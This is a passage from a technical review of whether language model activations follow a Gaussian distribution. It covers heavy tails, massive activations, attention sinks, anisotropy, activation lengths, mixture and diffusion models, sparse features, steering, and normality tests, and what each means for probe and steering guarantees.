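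Adam, the more common training method, rescales the update for each weight separately, which singles out the coordinate axes. In one of the paper's examples, one Adam step with learning rate $\eta$ turns a standard Gaussian coordinate into an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at $+\eta$ and $-\eta$. That mixture has lighter tails than a Gaussian, so the example shows that Adam can break normality but does not explain heavy tails.

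The main limitation of this theorem for probe guarantees is that its randomness comes from the starting weights, not from the choice of text. The theorem could hold for every text even if a coordinate's values formed two separate clusters across texts. The measurements also used tokens far from the start of each text, which excludes the first token, where the most extreme values occur.

### What residual connections do to the tails

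Activations have heavy tails even though each layer mixes many coordinates, and sums of many independent variables tend towards a Gaussian. In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) attribute these tails to residual connections, which add each layer's input unchanged to its output.

Their argument follows the excess kurtosis through one layer. Suppose the coordinates $x_i$ are independent, with equal variance and excess kurtosis $\gamma$. For a weighted sum of them, the excess kurtosis is

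$$\gamma\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}.$$

If the weights are all the same size, this equals $\gamma/d$ for $d$ coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, one round of such mixing would reduce an excess kurtosis of 73.5 to 0.018.

With a residual connection, the new coordinate is the old one plus a mixed term. If the mixed term is nearly Gaussian and independent of the old coordinate, with $r$ times its variance, an excess kurtosis of $\gamma$ becomes about $\gamma/(1+r)^2$. When the mixed term has 1% of the old coordinate's variance, the excess kurtosis falls by only 2%. Non-Gaussian features can therefore survive for many layers.

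This explains how heavy tails persist but not how they arise. Under these assumptions the addition still lowers the kurtosis slightly, so some layer has to produce the extreme values first. The independence assumption also matters, because if all the coordinates of a token share a scale that varies between tokens, mixing does not reduce the kurtosis.

Ji and colleagues compared 24-layer models with and without residual connections. With residual connections and AdamW, a version of Adam, the excess kurtosis of the activations rose throughout training. It rose more slowly with KL Shampoo, an optimiser that adjusts whole weight matrices, but remained high. In a model without residual connections, trained with KL Shampoo from orthogonal starting weights, the activations stayed close to Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of 0.26 in layer 16. According to their analysis, removing the residual connections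 is not enough to achieve this without also changing the optimiser and the starting weights.

At full precision, the more Gaussian model averaged 43.5% accuracy on eight tests, slightly below the 45.2% of the residual model trained with the same optimiser. With weights rounded to 8 bits and activations to 6 bits, the more Gaussian model scored 41.4% and the residual model 34.8%.

These results seem to conflict with those of Zhou and Bordelon, whose model had residual connections and a nearly Gaussian residual stream. The theories are compatible, since adding a Gaussian term to a Gaussian coordinate does not create heavy tails. The measurements may differ because of the optimisers. They may also differ because standardising each vector separately removes differences in size between tokens, and leaving out the first token removes the largest values.

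### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

Two kinds of extreme value occur in the residual stream. An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose mean or variance across many tokens is far larger than that of the other coordinates. GPT-2 small has two obvious ones, one positive and one negative, which occur in the same coordinates across tokens and layers. A massive activation is a value far above the typical scale that occurs in a few coordinates at a few tokens.

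Outlier dimensions and massive activations have different consequences for the theorems. An outlier dimension makes the spread very unequal between directions, but it is compatible with exact normality because a Gaussian can have any mean and covariance. Massive activations are not compatible with normality, because they split a coordinate's values into a large group of ordinary values and a small group very far away.

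Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations through the Llama and Qwen families. One or two early blocks, usually through their feed-forward parts, add the extreme values to the residual stream. The values persist through the middle layers because later blocks add contributions that are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end, one or a few blocks cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward part of layer 2 introduces the values and that of layer 31 removes them. Whether a probe encounters massive activations therefore depends on which layer it reads.

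The feed-forward part can produce such large values because it multiplies two projections of its input $h$. For the affected tokens, the nonlinear function on one of the projections changes almost nothing, so each output coordinate $k$ is approximately a quadratic function of $h$. In the affected coordinates a single direction $s$ dominates this function:

$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top h)^2 .$$

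Doubling the input's component along $s$ quadruples the output. The affected coordinates all have nearly the same $s$, which explains why they become large together and why their ratios, set by the factors $\lambda_k$, are nearly constant.

The tokens that trigger this are mostly the first token of a text and delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. The first token can attend only to itself, so each early attention part applies the same linear map to it in every text, which moves it towards $s$. When Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary item first in seven Llama and Qwen models, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items produced massive activations. Delimiters behave similarly because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves.

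Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, give a rival account in which massive activations emerge in one layer (layer 7 in Qwen3-4B, their main example). Before each layer's feed-forward part, the model normalises the activation and multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale factor. They found that in the layer where massive activations emerge, the first token's values are unusually concentrated on the coordinates with large scale factors, and the feed-forward part then amplifies them further. Afterwards, the first token's activation points in almost the same direction whatever the text.

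The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because Sun and colleagues absorb the learned scale factors into the weights that follow. Part of what Shi and colleagues attribute to normalisation therefore appears in Sun and colleagues' account as a property of the feed-forward part. The claim that a single layer is responsible is harder to defend, because Sun and colleagues found two blocks responsible in Qwen2.5 7B, in different layers. In models they trained with linear feed-forward parts or with attention only, large values built up gradually over several layers.

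### The link to attention sinks

Many attention heads put a large share of their weight on an attention sink, a token that has no relevance to the text and is usually the first one. Attention sinks and massive activations often occur at the same tokens, and normalisation connects the two phenomena.

Suppose a residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, and at the first token two of them are 1,000 while the rest are around 1. Normalisation rescales the vector to length 64, the square root of 4,096, so the two large values become about 45 and the rest about 0.045. At an ordinary token, the rest would have stayed around 1. Tokens with massive activations therefore have almost identical vectors after normalisation, and a head computes almost identical keys from them. The head can learn queries that match this fixed key, so that it attends to these tokens by default. According to Shi and colleagues,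 attention sinks begin in the layer immediately after the one where massive activations emerge.

However, sinks can occur without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time. The sink ratio measures how common sinks are across attention heads, and lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Model | Largest activation | Sink ratio (%) | Perplexity |
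|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 3,818 | 46.0 | 10.1 |
| No weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 12,275 | 33.8 | 10.4 |
| Attention only, no feed-forward parts | 637 | 73.9 | 10.8 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 520 | 44.7 | 9.8 |
| Bounded function of each coordinate instead of normalisation | 153 | 61.0 | 10.0 |

The last two designs greatly reduced massive activations without harming prediction. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate computed from the current activation. This removed the sinks and nearly all of the massive activations, with little effect on perplexity. One explanation is that a gate can reduce a head's output directly, so the head no longer has to direct its attention to a sink token to do this. How far activations are from Gaussian therefore depends on the model's design, and a measurement on Llama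 may not apply to a model with gates or extra normalisation.

### How rare values distort means and covariances

Even theorems that make no Gaussian assumption use means and covariances, and massive activations can dominate both. Suppose a coordinate equals 1,000 at 1 token in 100 and follows a standard Gaussian at the rest. Its mean is 10 and its variance is $0.99 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000^2 - 10^2 \approx 9{,}901$, so its standard deviation is about 99.5. A Gaussian with this mean and standard deviation would put only 3% of tokens between −4 and 4, but 99% of the tokens are in that range.

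The mean is also hard to estimate. A standard error of 0.1 takes about 990,000 independent tokens, compared with 100 for a standard Gaussian.

A difference of means can reflect something unrelated to the concept, such as text length. Suppose a coordinate equals 1,000 at the first token of every text and has the same standard Gaussian distribution at all other tokens in both classes. If toxic texts have 80 tokens and non-toxic texts have 100, the class means are 12.5 and 10. The difference of means is 2.5, although toxicity has no effect on the coordinate.

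Steering by a plain shift would subtract 2.5 from this coordinate at every toxic token. The class means would then match exactly, which gives linear guardedness. But ordinary toxic tokens would be centred on −2.5 and ordinary non-toxic tokens on 0, so a threshold halfway between them would classify 89% of ordinary tokens correctly. Before the edit, it was impossible to do better than chance on these tokens. The theorem about matching means still holds because it concerns the average over all tokens, but the edit would make the classes easier to distinguish at 99% of tokens.

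Linear discriminant analysis can instead almost ignore a useful coordinate. If toxicity did shift the ordinary values in the earlier example with rare large values, the method would give that coordinate about 1/9,900 of the weight it would give an uncorrelated coordinate with the same shift and a variance of 1.

Some methods are less exposed to this problem. Singh and colleagues used only the last token of each sentence, which avoids the first token, but if that last token is a full stop, it may still have a massive activation. RADIANT works on the outputs of attention heads, whose inputs are normalised. Normalisation reduces the effect of massive activations but does not remove it. In the example with two values of 1,000, it shrinks them to 45, but if they occur at 1% of tokens, the coordinate's standard deviation is still 4.6 instead of about 1.

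### Leaving out tokens or dimensions

The simplest remedy is to leave out the first token when estimating means and covariances. If all the massive activations in the example occur there, the mean returns to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. If half of them occur at delimiters, removing the first token leaves a mean of about 5 and a standard deviation of about 70, which is hardly better. This remedy therefore requires checking where the extreme values occur in the model and layer being studied.

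Leaving tokens out also means that the guarantee covers only the tokens that remain. This may matter little for steering, because a push at a token with massive activations has little effect. In the example with two values of 1,000, the next normalisation shrinks the push 22 times more than it would at an ordinary token. But large edits at early tokens can be harmful. When Liu and colleagues set small values to zero throughout a prompt, most of the damage came from changing the initial tokens, so they left those unchanged.

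Leaving whole dimensions out of the estimates removes their extreme values at every token, but it also discards their ordinary values. If an eraser never edits a coordinate, a linear predictor can still use it to predict the concept, so guardedness holds only for predictors that ignore that coordinate. Setting the coordinate to zero in the model removes that information, but the model may depend on the coordinate. In GPT-2, setting the outlier dimensions to zero makes the model's predictions much worse.

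Shi and colleagues tried a milder version of this in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. They masked some of the attention inputs with large learned scale factors, starting at the layer where massive activations emerge. The average score on five tests rose from 64.4% to 64.9% without further training. The masking weakened the attention sinks without eliminating them, so a model can tolerate some interference with these coordinates.

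## Measurements of the joint distribution: anisotropy, norms and clusters

Histograms of single coordinates cannot show how the coordinates vary together, and a vector may not be multivariate Gaussian even if every coordinate is Gaussian. Most measurements of the joint distribution summarize it in one or two numbers, such as the average angle between activations or the spread of their lengths. A few projects have instead fitted a model to the whole distribution.

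### Two meanings of anisotropy

Researchers call activations anisotropic when the activations all point in roughly the same direction, so that even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between their activations). Researchers also use the word when activations vary much more along some directions than others, so that their covariance matrix has a few large eigenvalues and many small ones.

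*Lost in State Space* (2026) gives an extreme example of the first kind in Mamba, a language model that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. For ten sentences on unrelated topics, such as cats, quantum mechanics and pizza, the final states had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. Averaging the same model's outputs over all tokens gave vectors with a similarity of 0.453.

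Average similarity mostly measures the mean. Suppose every activation has squared length $d$, the number of coordinates, as it does after the usual normalisation step. The squared length of the mean plus the total variance $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ then equals $d$, and the inner product of two independent activations averages $\|\mu\|^2$. The average cosine similarity is therefore

$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{d} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{d},$$

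an identity that *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) uses to show that similarity and total variance are not separate pieces of evidence.

A Gaussian can have any mean and covariance, so neither kind of anisotropy, high average cosine similarity or uneven covariance, is evidence that activations are non-Gaussian. For example, if a Gaussian has 4,096 independent coordinates, each with variance 1, and a mean vector of length 192, the average cosine similarity between its draws is about 0.9, even though it varies equally in every direction. A Gaussian centred on zero with nearly all its variance along one line has an extremely uneven covariance, but the average cosine similarity between its draws is zero because they point either way along the line equally often.

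A long mean vector can be mistaken for unequal variance across directions if the mean is not subtracted first. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) defines anisotropy as the largest squared singular value of a matrix of activations, divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. For the Gaussian with the long mean vector, this share is about 90% for the raw activations and about 1/4,096 after the mean is subtracted. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore reports cosine similarity before and after subtracting the mean.

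For the second kind, a common summary is the participation ratio, which *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses as a measure of effective dimension:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}.$$

The effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ equals $d$ if the variance is the same in every direction and 1 if all the variance lies along one line. A single outlier dimension can change it greatly. If one of 4,096 coordinates has standard deviation 20 and the rest have standard deviation 1, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is only 123. Effective rank, another common measure, uses the entropy of the eigenvalues and gives about 2,640 for the same distribution, so a reported effective dimension is hard to interpret without its formula.

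*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes how opinion about anisotropy has changed. Researchers first treated it as a defect because it makes similarity scores less useful. Later work found that some conclusions depended on fragile measures, that anisotropy may be inherent to attention, and that a perfectly even spread can conflict with clustering and linear classification. A toxicity probe illustrates the last point. If a share $p$ of texts is toxic and the class means differ by $\Delta\mu$, this difference adds $p(1-p)\,\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top$ to the pooled covariance. If the spread within each class is even, a concept that shifts the mean must therefore make the pooled spread uneven.

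### What uneven spread makes harder

In theory, linear discriminant analysis and LEACE adjust for any covariance. With Gaussian data and many more samples than coordinates, the relative error of an estimated covariance doesn't depend on how uneven the true one is. Unevenness matters when data are short and the estimate needs stabilising. Sadeghi and Becker stabilised it by adding $\lambda I$ to the covariance, and their best probes had $\lambda$ near the average variance. At that setting, a direction with average variance gets 1/2 of the weight that the exact inverse would give it, while a direction with 1% of the average variance gets 1/101 of the weight that the exact inverse would give it. If a concept is clearest along a low-variance direction, the probe will mostly miss it.

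Small samples also make the spread look more uneven than it is. With $n$ independent Gaussian samples, the estimated effective dimension $\hat d$ follows roughly

$$\frac{1}{\hat d} \approx \frac{1}{d_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{1}{n}.$$

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measured the vectors that individual layers add to Llama's residual stream, using 4,096 tokens and 4,096 coordinates. With that many tokens, a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction would have an effective dimension of about 2,048. The measured vectors had an effective dimension of about 500 to 800, which is probably too low for sampling error to explain.

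The same measurements show that a test can greatly overstate the evidence if it assumes equal variance in all directions. The paper counted a layer as correcting the previous one if the cosine similarity of their contributions was below −0.1. For random vectors with equal variance in 4,096 directions, cosine similarity has a standard deviation of 0.016, which would put −0.1 more than six standard deviations below zero. The paper instead compared contributions at different tokens and found a standard deviation of 0.033, which puts the threshold only about three standard deviations below zero.

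The size of a fixed-length steering vector relative to the spread of activations depends on its direction. A step of length 1 is a tenth of a standard deviation in a direction with standard deviation 10, but ten standard deviations in a direction with standard deviation 0.1. Clustering by Euclidean distance also gives most weight to the directions with the largest variance.

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The direction that the final linear map uses to score the predicted token was nearly perpendicular to the directions of greatest variance. A method that keeps only the high-variance directions could therefore discard much of what determines the next token.

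### How much the lengths of activations vary

In high dimensions, the vectors drawn from a Gaussian nearly all have about the same length. For a Gaussian centred on zero, the squared length has mean $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ and variance $2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)$. Its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is therefore $\sqrt{2/d_{\text{eff}}}$. A small relative change in a length is half the relative change in its square, so for the length itself

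$$\text{coefficient of variation} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\,d_{\text{eff}}}}.$$

With 4,096 equally variable coordinates this is 0.011. In the example with one outlier dimension, where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is 123, it is 0.064.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) measured this quantity in every layer of eight models, because its steering method changes an activation's direction and keeps its length. The measurements used the last token of each of 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA. The table gives the range of values across all layers after the first three, with the effective dimension a Gaussian centred on zero would need to produce it.

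| Model | Coefficient of variation of the length | Effective dimension needed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.017–0.080 | 78–1,730 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.018–0.034 | 430–1,540 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.054–0.128 | 31–170 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.022–0.146 | 23–1,030 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.005–0.072 | 96–20,000 |

The figures for Llama-3.1-8B fit a Gaussian with a moderately uneven covariance, but almost any figures would fit some Gaussian, since the effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ can be anything from 1 to 4,096. A real test would be to estimate $d_{\text{eff}}$ from the covariance of the same activations and compare the predicted spread of lengths with the measured one.

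Even a perfect match would not establish that activations are Gaussian. If every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, all vectors have exactly the same length, but their distribution is not Gaussian. More generally, if the coordinates are independent and all have excess kurtosis $\kappa$, the coefficient of variation of the length is $\sqrt{(2+\kappa)/(4d_{\text{eff}})}$, which is small in high dimensions. Many non-Gaussian distributions therefore produce concentrated lengths, although Guda introduces the concentration as a consequence of approximate normality.

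The squared length of a Gaussian vector with nonzero mean $\mu$ has mean $\|\mu\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ and variance $2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2) + 4\mu^\top\Sigma\mu$. In the earlier example with a mean vector of length 192, the coefficient of variation is 0.0048, less than half its value for the same Gaussian centred on zero. A large mean could explain the lowest value measured for Llama-3.2-1B, 0.005. The model's activations have 2,048 coordinates, and a Gaussian centred on zero with that many coordinates has a coefficient of variation of at least 0.016, so the activations in at least one layer don't follow such a distribution. Many non-Gaussian distributions could also explain the measurement.

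The measurements are better evidence against heavy tails that come from a random scale shared by all coordinates, as in a multivariate $t$ distribution. A shared scale makes the lengths of the vectors vary a lot, however many coordinates there are. For a multivariate $t$ with 5 degrees of freedom and a mean of zero, the coefficient of variation of the lengths is about 0.42, far above any value in the table. But a large mean could hide part of this variation too. The choice of tokens also matters, because the answers share a format and measuring only at the last token excludes the massive activations at the start of a text.

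A heavy-tailed model can still work better for extreme events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) fitted a distribution to a two-layer model's activations and sampled from it to estimate how often the model produces very unlikely tokens. On the hardest of three kinds of prompt, a Gaussian gave estimates at least a thousand times too low for 92% of the 12 target tokens. The share fell to 8% with a $t$ distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, and to about 0% with 3 degrees of freedom. On the other two kinds of prompt, the choice of distribution hardly mattered. The test was small, with one run per token, and its results partly reflect how well the sampling method explores the tails. They do not show that activations follow a $t$ distribution.

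### Mixtures of Gaussians

Means, covariances and lengths cannot reveal whether activations form clusters. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, looked for them by fitting mixtures of up to 32,000 Gaussians. In their model, an activation belongs to one of $K$ regions, and within region $k$ it has the form

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, $z$ is a vector of 10 independent standard Gaussians, and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise that is independent across coordinates. The matrix $W_k$ gives each region 10 directions of its own along which activations mainly vary. A full covariance matrix for every region would have far too many entries to estimate.

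They fitted 12 such mixtures, each to 100 million activations, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B and three values of $K$. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", and others covered a whole theme, such as films. With more regions, Gemma's became mostly narrow, while Llama's stayed mostly broad. Broad concepts often spanned several regions. Of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, according to a language model that read sample texts.

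Narrow regions are expected because, before the first layer, each token in the vocabulary has a single point as its activation. Where later layers have added little, each token still has its own cluster. A theorem about the last token of a sentence may avoid these separate clusters if most sentences end in the same punctuation mark.

The coherent themes are weaker evidence of clusters than they seem, because a mixture model could also find them in a single smooth Gaussian cloud where similar texts lie close together. It could divide the cloud into thousands of regions, each with a theme. It might need that many, because 10 directions cannot capture the variation of a cloud that spreads over hundreds. The relevant evidence is how much better the mixture fits than a simpler model.

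Shafran and colleagues found that replacing each activation with the nearest of $K$ cluster centres gave 1.3 to 1.5 times the squared error of the mixture with the same $K$, so the variation within regions has structure worth modelling. They also compared the mixtures with sparse autoencoders. The mixture with 32,000 regions had lower error than the autoencoders in layer 18 of Gemma (4.48 against 4.60) and layer 8 of Llama (0.004 against 0.023), and higher error in the other two layers. These results contradict the paper's statement that the autoencoders had the lower error in every setting.

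The most relevant baseline, a single region with the same number of directions, appeared only in tests of whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries a given piece of information. These tests used smaller mixtures. For facts about places, such as a city's country, one region did as well as the mixture. For a variable that marks the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, one region scored 35.0% in Gemma and 34.8% in Llama, while the mixture scored 80.2% and 70.5%.

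This suggests that some information depends on local structure. But a single region with a few dozen directions is a much weaker model than a full-covariance Gaussian, so the result does not show that the full Gaussian would fail. A direct test would compare the probability that each model assigns to new activations.

Activations could also form clusters even if single coordinates have bell-shaped histograms. Devoto and colleagues found that activations in the models they examined mostly had one peak. Suppose activations in 4,096 dimensions form 8,192 equally common clusters. The coordinates of the cluster centres are drawn at random from a standard Gaussian, and activations vary around their centre with standard deviation 0.3 in each coordinate. An activation is then about 19 from its own centre and at least 80 from nearly every other centre, so the clusters are well separated. But the histogram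 of every coordinate is almost perfectly Gaussian, and so are the histograms of nearly all projections in random directions.

A probe that points at one of these clusters is an exception. One text in 8,192 scores about 64, the other scores have a standard deviation of about 1, and the excess kurtosis is about 800. Researchers choose probe directions that separate some texts from others, so projections in random directions are a poor guide to how a probe's scores are distributed.

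### A diffusion model of activations

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) modelled the distribution of activations without assuming its shape in advance. They trained diffusion models on a billion activations from the middle layer of Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They standardised each activation $z_0$, mixed it with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ to get $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t\varepsilon$, and trained the model to predict $\varepsilon - z_0$ from $z_t$. To generate a new activation, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps.

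On the 1-billion-parameter model, activations generated by the largest diffusion model had a Fréchet distance of 0.53 from real activations, while reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder scored 1.99. Two samples of real activations scored 0.22, which is the best score to be expected. However, the Fréchet distance uses the formula for the transport cost between two Gaussians, so it compares only means and covariances. A Gaussian with the right mean and covariance would score close to 0.22 and beat the diffusion model, so these scores don't show whether the diffusion model captures structure beyond those two moments.

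They also plotted real and generated activations along the two directions of greatest variance, and the two clouds looked almost the same. But the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions also looked almost the same as real activations in such a plot, despite their higher Fréchet distance.

In a third check, Luo and colleagues mixed real activations half and half with noise, restored them with the diffusion model, and ran the remaining layers of the 8-billion-parameter language model on the result. The language model's prediction loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder. This check is more demanding because the later layers can respond to any feature of the distribution. The comparison with the autoencoder is not quite fair, though, because the two methods lose different information. Mixing in half noise leaves the directions with large variance almost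 intact, while the autoencoder reconstructs each activation from only a few features.

The training loss itself could answer the question about Gaussian shape. If activations were Gaussian, the best prediction of $\varepsilon - z_0$ would be a linear function of $z_t$. Averaged over all $t$ between 0 and 1, its squared error per coordinate is

$$\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sqrt{\lambda_i},$$

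where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the standardised activations' covariance. A linear predictor reaches this error for any distribution with that covariance. If a network does better on new activations, it must be using structure beyond the mean and covariance, and the difference shows how much there is.

Luo and colleagues' fitted scaling curve gives a loss of about 0.76 for their largest network on the smaller Llama. If the $k$-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to $1/k$, the best linear predictor has a loss of 1.08, so the network would have captured a lot of additional structure. If the eigenvalues fall off as $1/k^{1.5}$, the linear loss is 0.51, and the network would not have matched a Gaussian. Computing the covariance matrix of the activations would settle this. The loss kept falling with more computing power, which hints at complicated structure, but a network may also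 need a lot of training to learn a linear function well.

### Why sparse features predict non-Gaussian scores

A popular theory of how language models store information also predicts that activations are not Gaussian. It holds that an activation is a sum of feature directions, $x = \sum_i a_i f_i$, where there may be many more features than coordinates, but most of the strengths $a_i$ are zero in any given text. Sparse autoencoders rely on this theory.

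Projecting an activation onto one of the directions, $f_j$, gives the strength $a_j$ of that direction's feature plus interference from other features whose directions are not exactly perpendicular to $f_j$. The interference is a sum of many small terms, so it is often close to Gaussian. But $a_j$ is not Gaussian, because it is usually zero and occasionally large. If a feature is active in 1% of texts, always with the same strength, $a_j$ has an excess kurtosis of 95. If that strength is ten times the standard deviation of the interference, the whole projection has an excess kurtosis of 23.5. If it is only three times the standard deviation, the projection's excess kurtosis is 0.6, which makes it hard to distinguish from a Gaussian.

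The projection of an activation onto a random direction sums small contributions from every feature. If the features vary independently, this sum is nearly Gaussian for the same reason that the interference is. As with clusters, the directions that researchers care about look non-Gaussian even though most directions look Gaussian.

The theorems that assume Gaussian classes may be less affected than this suggests. If a label records exactly whether one feature is active, the feature's strength is constant within each class, so the scores there are a constant plus interference. They can then be close to Gaussian even though the pooled scores are not. But a label such as toxicity probably covers several features, such as those for insults, threats and slurs. Each would be active in only some toxic texts, so the toxic class would still have an irregular distribution.

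The theory may also be too simple. It predicts that a probe for a rare feature should score near zero on most tokens, apart from the interference, but many probes have clearly nonzero scores on most tokens. These probes may respond to several features at once, or the features may be active more often than people assume. Work with sparse autoencoders has not resolved this either. Shafran and colleagues judged 50 activations for each method and found that the features that made sense in context accounted for 29% of an autoencoder's reconstruction by size, compared with 96% for their mixtures.

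### Steered activations that no prompt produces

Clusters and sparse features leave gaps where ordinary activations rarely fall, and steering might push an activation into one. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves that adding a random steering vector almost surely gives an activation that no prompt produces. The theorem extends to a difference of means computed from at least two prompts per class. If someone instead picks a vector to make the steered activation match another prompt's, the activations at the next token almost surely differ. These results concern whether activations are exactly equal, not whether steering pushes them into gaps.

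In the proof, the squared distance between the steered activation of one prompt and the ordinary activation of another is treated as a function of the model's weights. If the model uses smooth functions such as GELU, this function is analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series around every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The paper constructs weights for which the distance is not zero, so the second case holds for each pair of prompts. Each prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so there are only countably many pairs, and combining their sets still gives a set with no volume. "Almost surely" refers to the random weights from which training starts, and an earlier theorem shows that the result still holds after a finite number of training steps.

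The theorem does not depend on the shape of the distribution, and it would hold even if activations were as close to Gaussian as a finite set of points can be. If we draw a million points from a Gaussian and add a random vector to one of them, the result almost surely equals none of the million points, even if the vector has a length of one billionth. A distribution's shape describes how much probability lies near a point, but the theorem does not measure how near a steered activation is to an ordinary one. It also assumes exact arithmetic, while real models round their numbers.

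The paper's experiments measured distances between activations in three models with up to about a billion parameters. A search that tried every vocabulary item at each position recovered the original prompt from ordinary activations. With steered activations, it failed at the first token because no token produced an activation close to the steered one. When the search chose the nearest token anyway, it usually recovered the original prompt. Putting as many as 64 examples of harmful answers before the question made the model comply more often, but moved its activations further from the steered ones.

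These distances still weight all directions equally, so they can hide the change that matters for a probe. In a Gaussian with 4,096 coordinates of variance 1, two random draws are about 90.5 apart. Moving one of them five standard deviations along the probe's direction typically changes that distance by less than 1%, although ordinary text would almost never produce such a probe score.

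## What normality tests can and cannot show, one coordinate at a time and jointly

A normality test starts from the hypothesis that a sample comes from some Gaussian distribution and reduces the sample to one number, the test statistic. The p-value is the probability that Gaussian data would give a statistic at least as extreme, and researchers usually reject normality when it is below 0.05. *Tests for multivariate normality* (Ebner and Henze, 2020) stresses that a high p-value does not confirm normality, because the sample may be too small to reveal the departure. A large enough sample of language model activations will always lead to rejection, because activations are discrete. For a theorem, what matters is how large the departure is and whether it affects the quantity in the proof.

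### Tests for one coordinate or score

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between the sample's cumulative distribution function $F_n$ and that of a Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$:

$$D = \max_x\left|F_n(x) - \Phi\left(\frac{x-m}{s}\right)\right|.$$

If $m$ and $s$ are fixed in advance, $D$ exceeds $1.36/\sqrt n$ in 5% of Gaussian samples of $n$ independent values. Estimating $m$ and $s$ from the same sample makes the fitted curve follow the data more closely, which lowers the 5% limit to about $0.89/\sqrt n$. For 1,000 values the limits are 0.043 and 0.028, so using the first with estimated parameters makes the test reject normality far too rarely.

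The KS test is weak in the tails, where both functions are close to 0 or 1. Suppose one of 1,000 otherwise Gaussian values lies ten standard deviations from the mean. It changes $D$ by only about 0.01, but it raises the excess kurtosis by nearly 8, about 50 times the standard error. The Jarque–Bera test would therefore reject normality. Its statistic is $n/6$ times the squared skewness (a measure of asymmetry) plus $n/24$ times the squared excess kurtosis. For large Gaussian samples, it follows a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, the distribution of the sum of two independent squared standard Gaussians.

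The Anderson–Darling test also compares distribution functions, but it gives more weight to the tails:

$$A^2 = n\int \frac{(F_n - F)^2}{F(1-F)}\,dF,$$

where $F$ is the Gaussian's distribution function. *Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods* (2026) applied this test to each coordinate of its embeddings separately.

The Shapiro–Wilk statistic $W$ is roughly the squared correlation between the sorted sample values and the matching Gaussian quantiles, so it is close to 1 for Gaussian data. *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) compared several normality tests on very large samples. KS gave extremely low p-values for every failure case, while Shapiro–Wilk gave high p-values for several of them. One possible reason is that $W$ does not depend on the mean or variance, so a Gaussian with the wrong variance passes.

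### Gaussian coordinates without a joint Gaussian

In the earlier coin-toss example, $Y$ is either the standard Gaussian $X$ or $-X$. Both coordinates are exactly Gaussian, so a normality test on either one alone passes as often as it would for any other Gaussian data, however large the sample. But $X+Y$ is 0 half the time and $2X$ otherwise. No Gaussian with positive variance takes a single value half the time, so the pair is not jointly Gaussian.

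Testing pairs of coordinates can also miss joint non-Gaussianity. If we draw three independent standard Gaussians and flip the sign of the third whenever their product is negative, any two of the resulting coordinates are independent Gaussians, but the product of all three is always positive. *Beyond correlation in spatial statistics modeling* (2014) gives a larger example using non-Gaussian vectors with 30 coordinates. Most of the 435 coordinate pairs passed a bivariate version of the Shapiro–Wilk test.

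The distributions of all linear projections together determine the joint distribution (the Cramér–Wold theorem), which is why a multivariate Gaussian is defined as a distribution whose linear projections are all Gaussian. One clearly non-Gaussian projection therefore refutes joint normality, but finding any finite number of Gaussian projections does not prove it.

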